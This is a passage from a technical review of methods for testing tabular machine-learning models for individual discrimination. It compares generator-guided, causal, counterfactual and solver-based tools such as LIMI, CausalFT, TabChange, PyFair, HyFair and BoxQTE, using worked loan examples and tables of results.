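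Without the two side candidates, LIMI found about half as many discriminatory instances. The surrogate boundary made a larger difference. On the Adult data, LIMI without side candidates found an average of 56,637 instances with the fitted boundary and 8,418 with a randomly placed one.

### Counts and naturalness

Xiao and colleagues gave each tester up to an hour per model, on seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They also measured naturalness, which is how closely a set of discriminatory instances resembles the real data. Half of the score compares the distribution of values in each column, and half compares the relationships between pairs of columns. A perfect match scores 100 percent. The table gives averages over the seven combinations.

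| Tester | Instances, neural networks | Instances, random forests | Naturalness, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMI | 149,711 | 10,780 | 81.3% |
| ExpGA | 49,981 | 4,323 | 55.3% |
| NeuronFair | 8,301 | not applicable | 69.4% |
| EIDIG | 8,222 | not applicable | 69.0% |
| SG | 8,121 | 4,881 | 48.6% |
| ADF | 7,987 | not applicable | 69.1% |
| AEQUITAS | 2,451 | 317 | 58.3% |

The time limit favoured LIMI, which processes vectors quickly and doesn't search around seeds. In the 2025 comparison by GRFT's developers, where ADF ran for 11 hours on average, LIMI found fewer instances than any of the other five testers.

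LIMI's large counts seem to come more from speed than from a high hit rate. For gender in the credit data, it worked through all its starting vectors in about 40 minutes and found 16.5 discriminatory instances per 100 vectors, with up to three attempts per vector. By comparison, 15.5 percent of the real records were discriminatory. For gender in the MEPS data, LIMI found 11.0 per 100 vectors, compared with 11.7 percent of real records. If LIMI's counts exclude repeats, its true hit rate was somewhat higher. Its clearest advantage over checking real records is that it can keep generating new cases, whereas the credit table has only 600 records, of which about 93 are discriminatory for gender.

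The naturalness scores show that LIMI's instances resemble the data more closely as a group, as expected from a generator trained to match the data. A group can still score well if it contains a few unrealistic instances, such as 10-year-old borrowers. The score also covers only the instances that LIMI generates, not the counterparts that the pair check creates by changing the protected attribute. For example, the pair check could change the sex in a realistic record of a wife, creating a record of a male wife, without lowering LIMI's score.

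LIMI depends on a good generator. If the training data contain few very young graduates, for example, the generator will probably produce few of them too, and LIMI will seldom test them. An outside tester without a suitable dataset can't train a generator. Pretrained generators are widely available for images, but Xiao and colleagues expect text to be harder because text generators tend to produce a limited range of outputs.

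The surrogate may also fit badly. On the credit data, it ranked a randomly chosen approval above a randomly chosen refusal only 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 84 to 86 percent on the other three datasets. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the credit table, which probably led the neural network to memorise its training data. LIMI still found its highest counts of discriminatory cases there, perhaps because the network discriminated so often that LIMI could find many cases even with a poorly fitting surrogate.

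### Does retraining on realistic cases work better?

Xiao and colleagues tested whether naturalness matters for repair by retraining the networks on the original data plus discriminatory instances from one tester. The number of added instances equaled 30 percent of the original data. Retraining with LIMI's instances reduced discrimination the most.

| Source of instances | Average reduction, random inputs | Average reduction, real records |
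|---|---|---|
| LIMI | 46% | 33% |
| NeuronFair | 15% | 15% |
| ExpGA | 6% | 9% |

The figures for NeuronFair and ExpGA are calculated from the ratios that Xiao and colleagues report. For age in the bank data, the share of real records that were discriminatory fell from 27.9 to 17.0 percent with LIMI's instances, but only to 26.4 percent with NeuronFair's. Accuracy fell by less than 1 percent on average.

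This fits the objection that retraining on impossible profiles corrects the model's treatment of people who cannot exist. But LIMI's instances also worked best when the retrained models were tested on random inputs, where realism should be no advantage. They may have worked better because they are more varied. LIMI's instances come from separate random vectors, while many of NeuronFair's and ExpGA's are variants of the same few profiles. Retraining on discriminatory instances found by random sampling, which are varied but often unrealistic, would help to separate the two explanations.

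### Causal knowledge as a guide to the search

Du and Chen use the links between attributes to find more discriminatory instances. Their method, CausalFT, is an add-on for existing testers:

1. Fit a causal graph to the training data, with arrows running from causes to effects. The default method, LiNGAM, assumes that each attribute is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise that doesn't follow a normal distribution.
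2. Find the attributes that the protected attribute affects directly and that lie on a path to the outcome. Pick the one with the largest estimated effect as its partner.
3. During the search, treat the partner as if it were protected too. The two members of a pair may differ in both attributes, while the tester varies all the others.
4. At the end, apply the usual definition. If a pair differs in both attributes, look in the test data for a record that differs from one of its members only in the protected attribute and gets a different decision.

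In the law school data, CausalFT matches race with the law school admission test score, which has an estimated effect of 4.75, compared with 2.29 for the next attribute. In the Adult data, it matches gender with relationship, whose values include husband and wife. CausalFT thus identifies the attribute that makes changing gender alone unrealistic, but it uses this only to guide the search. The final pairs still differ only in gender, so they can include a woman recorded as a husband.

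Du and Chen tried CausalFT with six testers, four types of model and eight datasets. It improved the results significantly in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons and took at most about 270 extra seconds. The size of the gain varied. Out of 10,000 generated inputs, the number of discriminatory instances found by NeuronFair rose from 3,020 to 3,440 for gender in a Dutch census table, and the number found by SG rose from 1,900 to 2,540 for race in a crime table. The number found by EIDIG fell slightly for gender in the Adult data, from 3,080 to 3,010. Choosing the partner by causal effect did better than choosing it by correlation in 831 comparisons and about equally well in another 432.

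These gains don't require the causal graph to be right. When Du and Chen refitted the graph to resampled data, the versions produced by LiNGAM differed by 1.6 arrows on average, fewer than those from two other methods. But a graph can be stable and still contain mistakes, and theirs for the Adult data has a path from age through marital status to gender, although marriage doesn't change anyone's gender. Such a mistake only wastes effort in a search, because the final check uses the model itself, but it would be more serious if the graph were used to define discrimination.

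It is less clear whether CausalFT makes the test cases more realistic. Du and Chen write that one member of every pair must come from the test data, so its profile would belong to a real person. The test portion of the German credit data has about 300 records. With two genders, at most about 600 inputs can share a profile with a test record, yet NeuronFair with CausalFT is reported to have found 3,310 distinct discriminatory instances. Either the rule was looser than described or the counts include something else.

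### Changing dependent attributes in TabChange

A tester that knows a program's rules can update dependent attributes exactly. *Fairness Invariants* does this for its small hand-written programs, but a dataset about real people comes with no such rules. Dahal and Kacker (2026), in *TabChange*, learn the dependencies from the data instead. They point out that even testers designed to produce natural instances simply flip the protected attribute.

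TabChange first measures the mutual information between the protected attribute and each of the others, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. If no value exceeds 0.1, TabChange simply flips the protected attribute. Otherwise, it trains three networks. An encoder compresses each record into a latent vector, a discriminator predicts the protected attribute from this vector, and a decoder rebuilds the record from the vector and the protected attribute. Training pushes the encoder to leave out information about the protected attribute so that the discriminator fails, and the decoder then has to get that information from the value it receives. To create a counterpart, TabChange encodes a person's record and decodes the result with a different protected value. If the protected attribute is sex, for example, "husband" should become "wife", while unrelated attributes stay nearly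 the same.

Dahal and Kacker compared TabChange with two other generative methods on 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. They counted a counterpart as valid if it broke none of the rules that a program had extracted from the data and if no other method produced a natural counterpart closer to the original person. TabChange had the highest rate of valid counterparts in eight of the 11 combinations.

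In five of those eight cases, however, TabChange only flipped the protected attribute. Its networks came first in only three of the six cases where it used them. For sex in the Adult data, 63.9 percent of its counterparts were valid, against 32.8 percent for the next best method, but training took 46 minutes. For sex in a health insurance table, 1.5 percent of its counterparts were valid, against 97.4 percent for the best method, and for age in the bank data, 3.8 percent were valid, against 85.3 percent.

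Plain flips also broke extracted rules in cases that TabChange classed as safe. For sex and age in the German credit data, mutual information was only 0.04, but more than half of the flipped records broke at least one rule. Checking attributes one pair at a time can miss a dependency that involves several attributes.

The experiments assessed the counterparts but did not use them to test a model for discrimination. In such a test, if TabChange changed a man's record to a woman's and also lowered the working hours, the model's decision might change because of the hours. Someone would then have to decide whether that counts as discrimination.

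Other methods define the comparison differently. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses counterfactual fairness, which requires a causal model. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) matches each loan applicant with a real applicant from another group who has comparable finances, so it needs neither a causal model nor invented people. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), Alvarez and Ruggieri build on situation testing, which has roots in discrimination law, and ask what the decision would have been if the person had belonged to another group.

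### False alarms and missed cases

Yu used FairLay-ML, a tool for debugging unfair models, to measure how often plain flips give the wrong result. Yu adjusted related attributes by hand in 100 random test cases for sex from the Adult data, then compared the results with those of the plain flip. The plain flip wrongly indicated discrimination in 20.4 percent of the cases that showed none after adjustment, and missed 27.5 percent of the cases that did show it.

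These percentages correspond to 10 false alarms in 49 cases and 14 missed cases in 51. In one false alarm, the model predicted a high income for a Black husband who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner. Changing only his sex to female lowered the prediction, but changing "husband" to "wife" as well restored it.

With so few cases, either rate could easily be off by ten percentage points. The false alarms are also false only if the adjusted comparison is the right one. Under the narrow definition, the cleaner is a discriminatory instance, because the model's answer depends on the sex it receives. He counts as a false alarm only because the model would have given the same answer to a realistic woman with the same background.

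People also disagree about what a realistic counterpart looks like. In a second study, Yu asked 17 students to turn a man with a favourable prediction into a woman with an unfavourable one by changing up to seven attributes. Nine succeeded. In all 12 assessments of the results, their classmates considered the woman possible in the real world, but in six they judged her too different from the original man. Some participants thought a separated person could still be recorded as a husband or wife, and others thought changing the country of origin made the two people too different.

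Chockler and Halpern give an extreme example of a false alarm. In it, every woman has a low salary and low impulsivity, and every man has a high salary and high impulsivity. The bank approves anyone who asks for a small loan, has a high salary or has low impulsivity, so everyone gets a loan. If a tester changes the sex of a woman who wants a large loan and updates her impulsivity to match, but keeps her salary fixed, the result is a man with a low salary and high impulsivity. The bank would refuse him, so the tester would find discrimination, although no such man exists.

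### Discrimination through proxies

More realistic profiles don't help detect discrimination if the model never receives the protected attribute. Suppose the loan model no longer takes gender as an input and instead gives the three extra points to subscribers of a certain magazine. If 90 percent of applicants of gender 1 subscribe and 10 percent of gender 0 do, and all combinations of income and savings are equally common, the model approves 52.3 percent of gender 1 and 30.7 percent of gender 0. Every tester that uses the plain pair check, including LIMI, would still find nothing. TabChange might detect the difference, because it could change the subscription along with gender.

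Chockler and Halpern propose a broader test for the regulator. The bank must disclose what data it collects about applicants, including their protected attributes, and how it calculates the model's inputs from these data. The bank can also ask the regulator to allow certain inputs, such as salary, even though they are correlated with gender. The software is fair if changing an applicant's protected attributes never changes the decision when the allowed inputs are held fixed and all others are recalculated.

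This test detects an input that the bank calculates from gender, unless the bank is allowed to use that input. In one example, the bank is allowed to use salary but replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women, so a salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The model can then decide by gender alone. Since the test holds salary fixed, it finds nothing, and the regulator can discover this only by examining how the bank calculates the input.

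The test also misses proxies that the bank collects separately. Suppose the bank learns from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion influences which holidays people celebrate, but nothing in the bank's system links the two. Changing the applicant's recorded religion therefore doesn't change the recorded holidays, and the decision stays the same.

Chockler and Halpern therefore add a separate check for proxies, which uses data on real applicants. It asks whether the inputs that are not allowed reveal anything about a protected attribute beyond what the allowed inputs already reveal. Let p be the probability that an applicant has a certain protected value, given only the allowed inputs, and q the same probability once the regulator also knows the other inputs. The regulator requires

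|q − p| / s < ε

for every combination of values common enough to measure. Here s is the standard deviation of the protected attribute, and the regulator chooses the threshold ε. In the magazine example, with equal numbers of each gender and no allowed inputs, learning that an applicant subscribes raises the probability of gender 1 from 50 to 90 percent. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the result is 0.8, far above any reasonable threshold.

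The regulator has to check combinations of inputs as well as single ones. For example, pet ownership might be equally common among men and women but correlate with high salaries only among men. Knowing whether someone owns a pet would then not help predict their gender by itself, but it would help when combined with their salary.

A proxy check shows that the inputs contain information about gender, but not that the model uses it. A model that received the magazine subscription as an input but did not use it would also fail the check. The check also depends on how well the regulator can detect proxies, and Chockler and Halpern warn that a bank with better machine-learning software might find ones the regulator misses.

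## Analysing the model itself in PyFair, HyFair and BoxQTE

Someone who can read a model's weights or trees can sometimes prove that it never discriminates, or calculate firm limits on how often it does. A black-box tester can't prove this without running the model on every possible input. Adapting a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, Akash and colleagues say that testing can show the presence of discrimination but never its absence.

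PyFair and HyFair analyse neural networks, and BoxQTE analyses ensembles of decision trees. Each translates the model into formulas and passes them to a constraint solver. If the solver finishes, it has either found a discriminatory pair or established that there is none.

### Two copies of one network

Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, built PyFair around two copies of the network under test. Both copies receive the same profile, except that the protected values may differ. A final step outputs 1 if their decisions differ. Any input that produces a 1 is a discriminatory pair, and if no input does, the original network never discriminates.

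PyFair looks for such an input by concolic testing, a form of symbolic execution that runs a program on actual numbers and records the formulas it computes along the way. This suits networks made of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or 0 otherwise, so it acts as a branch that is either on or off. Once we know which neurons are on, the network only involves addition and multiplication by constants, which a solver can handle exactly.

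The loan model needs only one such neuron:

max(0, income + savings + 3 × gender − 11.5)

The model grants a loan if the result is positive. With gender set to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other, there are four combinations to check.

| Neuron, gender 0 | Neuron, gender 1 | Income + savings must be | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | at most 8.5 | both refused |
| on | on | above 11.5 | both get the loan |
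| off | on | above 8.5 and at most 11.5 | discriminatory, such as income 5 and savings 4 |
| on | off | above 11.5 and at most 8.5 | impossible |

Suppose the bank changes the weight on gender from 3 to 0. Both neurons then switch on at 11.5, so the last two rows are impossible. The copies agree in the other two rows, which proves that the model never discriminates by gender. The proof takes four calls to the solver, and would take four even if income had a billion possible values, because the number of calls depends on the number of neurons, not the number of possible inputs.

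### Exact conditions and complete proofs

SG also negates conditions and solves for new inputs, but its conditions come from surrogate trees, which are approximate and vary from one fit to the next. PyFair uses the network's own conditions, so it can represent the loan model's diagonal boundary exactly. If the solver finds a combination of conditions impossible, that result holds for the network itself, so PyFair never has to check the combination again.

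The drawback is the number of combinations. Two copies of a network with 10 neurons have up to 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and two copies of one with 100 neurons have up to 2²⁰⁰. The solver can often rule out large groups at once, because when two conditions contradict each other it can discard every combination that contains both, but the number left can still be enormous.

A PyFair proof is complete only if the solver's formulas match the network's decision exactly, the permitted range of each input is correct, and the solver settles every combination before time runs out. An exact match is possible when the network uses ReLU neurons and its final step picks the highest output or compares a total with a threshold. Curved functions such as the sigmoid don't fit into linear formulas.

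GC4, a network trained on the German credit data, shows why these conditions matter. PyFair explored all its branches with age and sex protected and found no discriminatory pair. Yet Fairify, an older verifier, found discrimination by sex in GC4, and any such pair also counts when age and sex are both protected. The two results can't both be right if the network and input ranges were the same. Huang and colleagues call their own result inconclusive. The network's final sigmoid may be the cause, since they replaced it with a plain threshold when they later tried to prove fairness.

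### PyFair on 25 networks

Huang and colleagues used 12 networks trained on the Adult data, eight on the bank data and five on the credit data. They first tested PyCT, the concolic tester that PyFair extends. PyCT uses a single copy of the network and, for one person at a time, looks for a protected value that changes the result. With 1,500 random people per network, it found discrimination in 23 of the 25 networks, compared with 19 for Fairify.

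The comparison did not give the two tools equal time. Fairify had 30 minutes per network, while PyCT ran 30 processes in parallel and took ten hours for one of its successes. Within 30 minutes, PyCT succeeded on 20 networks, only one more than Fairify.

*Fairify* (2022) also gives the solver two copies of the network, but first divides the input space into parts. Within each part, it finds the neurons that can never switch on and removes them. If the solver still takes too long, Fairify removes more neurons using rules of thumb, such as one based on the size of their weights. A result from this last step applies to the trimmed network, which may not behave exactly like the original.

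PyFair's double network found discrimination in 15 of the 17 census and credit networks, with several protected attributes varying at once. The quickest success took 10 seconds and the slowest over 11 hours. The two exceptions were GC4 and a network on which PyFair ran out of time.

Huang and colleagues also ran PyFair on a census network before and after retraining on instances from ADF or EIDIG. It found a discriminatory pair in all four versions, and sooner in the retrained ones. They take this as support for the view that constraint-based methods are often better than sampling at detecting subtle bias, but their figures suggest the opposite. In the fairest version, changing the protected values at random changed the decision for 1 percent of sampled people, so a random tester would need about 100 pair checks to find a case, whereas PyFair took more than four hours.

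A solver is more useful when a network has no discrimination to find. To test this, Huang and colleagues made five fair networks by setting every weight on age to zero in the credit networks. PyFair proved two fair within the 30-minute limit, one in 40 seconds and the other with two seconds to spare. It reached no conclusion on the remaining three. These should have been easy cases, because anyone who reads the weights can see that age has no effect. A network that uses age in its calculations, but never enough to change a decision, would be a harder and more realistic test.

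### Clusters of outcomes in HyFair

HyFair, which Akash and colleagues built, measures how erratic a model is, whereas a pair check only shows whether a decision changes. HyFair runs the network on one profile with many different values of the protected attributes and counts the clearly different scores.

Let f be the network's score, from 0 to 1, x a profile and z a protected value. HyFair divides the scores into bands of width ε = 0.05. The profile's k-discrimination is the number of bands that contain at least one score:

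k(x) = number of different values of ⌊f(x, z) / ε⌋ over all z

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Suppose a profile scores 0.12, 0.14, 0.31, 0.33 and 0.58 in five age groups. The scores fall into three bands, so k is 3. The maximum is 20, because there are only 20 bands. Gender with two values can never give more than 2, so the measure is most useful for attributes such as age.

HyFair encodes two copies of the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It represents each neuron's weighted total as a − s, where neither a nor s can be negative and a variable set to 0 or 1 forces one of them to be zero. A total of 3 gives a = 3 and s = 0, and a total of −2 gives a = 0 and s = 2. The neuron's output is a, as ReLU requires. The solver then looks for the profile and the two protected values that give the largest gap in score.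 If the largest possible gap is at most 0.05, HyFair certifies the network as fair.

This certificate doesn't match the narrow definition of discrimination. It passes scores of 0.49 and 0.51, which lead to a refusal and a loan, but fails scores of 0.10 and 0.20, which both lead to a refusal. HyFair's counts therefore can't be compared with those of testers that look for changed decisions.

If the solver finds a larger gap, HyFair uses that profile as a seed and searches for the highest k. It searches mainly by simulated annealing, which always accepts a better candidate and sometimes a worse one to avoid getting stuck. When the search stops improving, the solver supplies another profile.

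### What HyFair found and what it certified

Akash and colleagues compared HyFair's solver with Fairify on 20 census and bank networks of 10 to 318 neurons each. HyFair found more discriminatory instances on 17 of them. On the census network AC2, it found 18.6 per run on average, the first after 2.7 seconds, while Fairify found 0.6 and took 75 seconds. Fairify's instances tended to lie close together, whereas HyFair's came from different regions.

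The certificates are less convincing. Akash and colleagues state that they certified two of the bank networks, BM4 and BM7, and left them out of the later search, but neither network should count as proved fair. Fairify found discriminatory instances in both. In BM7 it found 8.4 per run, and the worst of them had about five clusters. Scores in five different bands must span more than 0.15, so the network can't satisfy a limit of 0.05 on the same inputs. The solver had a limit of 100 seconds and may have found nothing in that time. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their certification depends on the time limit and the seed, and that they may not be able to guarantee fairness in general.

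On the other 18 networks, each search run lasted four hours. The highest k was between 16 and 20 on the census networks and between 6 and 9 on the bank networks. Some census profiles could therefore get almost any score depending on the protected value. Simulated annealing did best or tied for best on 17 of the 18 networks, but a random walk reached the same average maximum on 11, and the two methods never differed by more than one cluster. Guidance therefore added little, though the solver supplied the seeds for both searches.

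### Explaining the worst cases with a tree

HyFair also fits a decision tree, but unlike SG and AFT, it does so after the search, to describe what the search found:

1. Take a profile with a very high k and create 5,000 similar ones.
2. Work out k for each and label the top 5 percent "high".
3. Fit a tree that separates the high profiles from the rest. Each path to a "high" leaf is a possible explanation.
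4. Create profiles that break the path's conditions. Keep the explanation if their average k is much lower.

One explanation for AC2 describes people who work roughly 39 to 64 hours a week, are not married to a civilian spouse, have capital gains of up to $11,000, and have certain types of job and countries of origin. When Akash and colleagues broke the conditions of AC2's explanations, the average k fell from 11.7 to 2.5.

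They compared these trees with LIME by collecting the three most important attributes from its explanations of each version of a person. Changing the attributes that HyFair identified reduced k more than changing LIME's did in over 78 percent of cases, but on AC2 the reductions were nearly equal, at 9.2 and 9.1.

The explanations can also serve as guardrails, rules that stop the network from deciding on the profiles they describe. On the census network AC2, this cut the share of searched profiles that were discriminatory from 87.7 to 37.6 percent, but on AC1, another census network, the share rose from 53.3 to 68.6 percent. Guardrails don't make the network fairer, and somebody still has to decide about the people whose profiles they block.

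Retraining on the discovered instances reduced accuracy by 2 percent at most, but it often raised the highest k even when it made discriminatory instances rarer. On the census network AC8, it made both worse. The share of searched profiles that were discriminatory rose from 57 to 81 percent, and the number with the highest k rose from about nine to 1,255. A developer who retrains a network this way has to test it again from the start.

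### Measuring the share of discriminatory inputs

A verifier can't prove that a discriminating model is fair, but it can calculate how much of the input space is affected. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) does this for neural networks. It takes a range of profiles at once and calculates limits on the network's output for each value of the protected attribute. If the limits show that the decision is always the same, every profile in the range is fair. If the limits are too loose to tell, the method splits the range in two and tries again.

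In one example, a network scores job applicants on an interview mark from 1 to 5 and on experience from 0 to 5 years, which gives 30 profiles. FairQuant can't decide at once whether all 30 are fair, so it splits them and proves that the 12 with a mark of 4 or 5 are. After another split, it proves the same for the six with a mark of 3, so at least 60 percent of the profiles are fair.

Ordinary robustness verifiers can't replace such a method. They prove that small changes to an input don't alter the output, so using one to cover the whole input space would mean proving that everyone gets the same decision. Kim and colleagues also found that Fairify could certify only networks with up to about 100 neurons. FairQuant often finished in seconds where Fairify timed out after 30 minutes.

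### Boxes in a tree ensemble

BoxQTE can calculate the share exactly for tree ensembles. An input follows one path through each tree, and each path sets limits on some attributes. Together, the paths define a box, a region with a fixed range for every attribute. All inputs in a box reach the same leaves, so they get the same score. The boxes never overlap, and together they fill the input space.

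Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a small loan model, whose first two trees are enough to show the method. Income ranges from 0 to 1,000 and age from 0 to 100, while race is coded from 0 to 4.

| Tree | Applicant | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | race 0–1, income below 300 | −0.17 |
| 1 | race 0–1, income 300 or more | 0.85 |
| 1 | race 2–4 | −0.02 |
| 2 | income below 600, race 0–2 | 0.70 |
| 2 | income below 600, race 3–4 | 1.62 |
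| 2 | income 600 or more, age below 50 | −0.19 |
| 2 | income 600 or more, age 50 or more | 1.75 |

The model adds the two values and grants a loan if the total is positive. Three leaves in one tree and four in the other make 12 combinations. Four of these are impossible, such as an income both below 300 and above 600, which leaves eight boxes.

| Income | Race | Age | Total | Share of input space |
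|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 600 | 3–4 | any | 1.60 | 24.0% |
| 600 or more | 2–4 | 50 or more | 1.73 | 12.1% |
| below 300 | 0–1 | any | 0.53 | 12.0% |
| 300 to 600 | 0–1 | any | 1.55 | 12.0% |
| below 600 | 2 | any | 0.68 | 12.0% |
| 600 or more | 2–4 | below 50 | −0.21 | 11.9% |
| 600 or more | 0–1 | 50 or more | 2.60 | 8.1% |
| 600 or more | 0–1 | below 50 | 0.66 | 7.9% |

The model refuses applicants in only one box, which covers races 2 to 4, ages under 50 and incomes of at least 600. To find discrimination, BoxQTE looks for a box with the opposite decision that an applicant could reach by changing only their race. Only the last box in the table qualifies, because the others require a different income or age. The model therefore discriminates by race among all applicants under 50 with an income of at least 600, and nowhere else. These two boxes make up 19.8 percent of the input space.

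Real ensembles have too many combinations of leaves to list. Fifty trees with eight leaves each allow up to 8⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, although most are impossible. BoxQTE therefore uses a solver to find a discriminatory pair of inputs and notes which two boxes they belong to. It then rules out that pair of boxes and runs the solver again, until the solver finds no more discriminatory pairs.

### Bounds before the search is finished

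BoxQTE can report limits on the answer at any point. Let C be the share of the input space in the boxes it has finished checking, and D the share it has found to be discriminatory. The total discriminatory share must then lie between

D and D + (1 − C)

because the unchecked part could turn out to be entirely fair or entirely discriminatory. BoxQTE gives priority to large boxes so that the gap closes quickly. In the example, the five largest boxes cover 72.1 percent of the space and contain no discrimination, so the total is between 0 and 27.9 percent. The sixth box is discriminatory throughout, which changes the limits to 11.9 and 27.9 percent. The seventh lowers the upper limit to 19.8 percent, and the last raises the lower limit to the same figure. Unlike the margin of error in Themis, these limits are certain.

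The method can also allow for small differences between two people. Zhao and colleagues let each numerical attribute differ by up to 10 percent of its range. Almost any useful model would fail under this rule, since two nearly identical people can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. BoxQTE can therefore restrict the check to inputs on which the model is confident, for example those where it assigns its decision a probability above 70 percent.

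The main experiment used the same models as the one-hour comparison with black-box testers. Of its 25 runs, ten checked fairness without a tolerance, ten checked fairness with one, and five checked robustness. BoxQTE reached the exact answer in all 25, taking 131 seconds on average and 557 at most. Zhao and colleagues compared it with FairQuant's repeated splitting, which they adapted to trees. The best version of this finished nine of the ten fairness runs without a tolerance, three of them faster than BoxQTE, but none of the other 15 runs.

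In three of the fairness runs, BoxQTE proved in under a tenth of a second that the model never discriminated, probably because the trees never split on the protected attribute.

### Access, model type and scale

All three tools need a copy of the model's internals, so most outside testers can't use them. PyFair and HyFair also work only on networks whose neurons they can write as piecewise linear functions, and BoxQTE works only on tree-based models. BoxQTE would have to approximate one step to handle boosted ensembles that choose between more than two outcomes.

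Scale is the harder limit. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that even deciding whether a tree ensemble has a single discriminatory pair is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method to be fast on every large ensemble. Counting such pairs is harder still, so the paper's tool, XCount, estimates the number to within 10 percent of the true count with 90 percent confidence. The tests covered 3,194 problems, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees between three and six levels deep. With a limit of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory, XCount solved 1,552 of them, and the next best method solved 721.

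XCount, however, counts regions, which can differ greatly in size. It divides the input space along every threshold in the model, which would give 18 regions for the two-tree loan model. If any change of race is allowed, three of them are discriminatory. These three make up 16.7 percent of the regions but 19.8 percent of the inputs, and the two figures could differ much more in a model with more uneven thresholds.

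A tester without access to the model could still run BoxQTE on a surrogate, such as the tree ensemble that Zhao and colleagues suggest in place of AFT's single tree. BoxQTE would find every discriminatory region of the surrogate, and the tester could draw candidates from those regions. But a proof that the surrogate never discriminates would not prove the same of the model.
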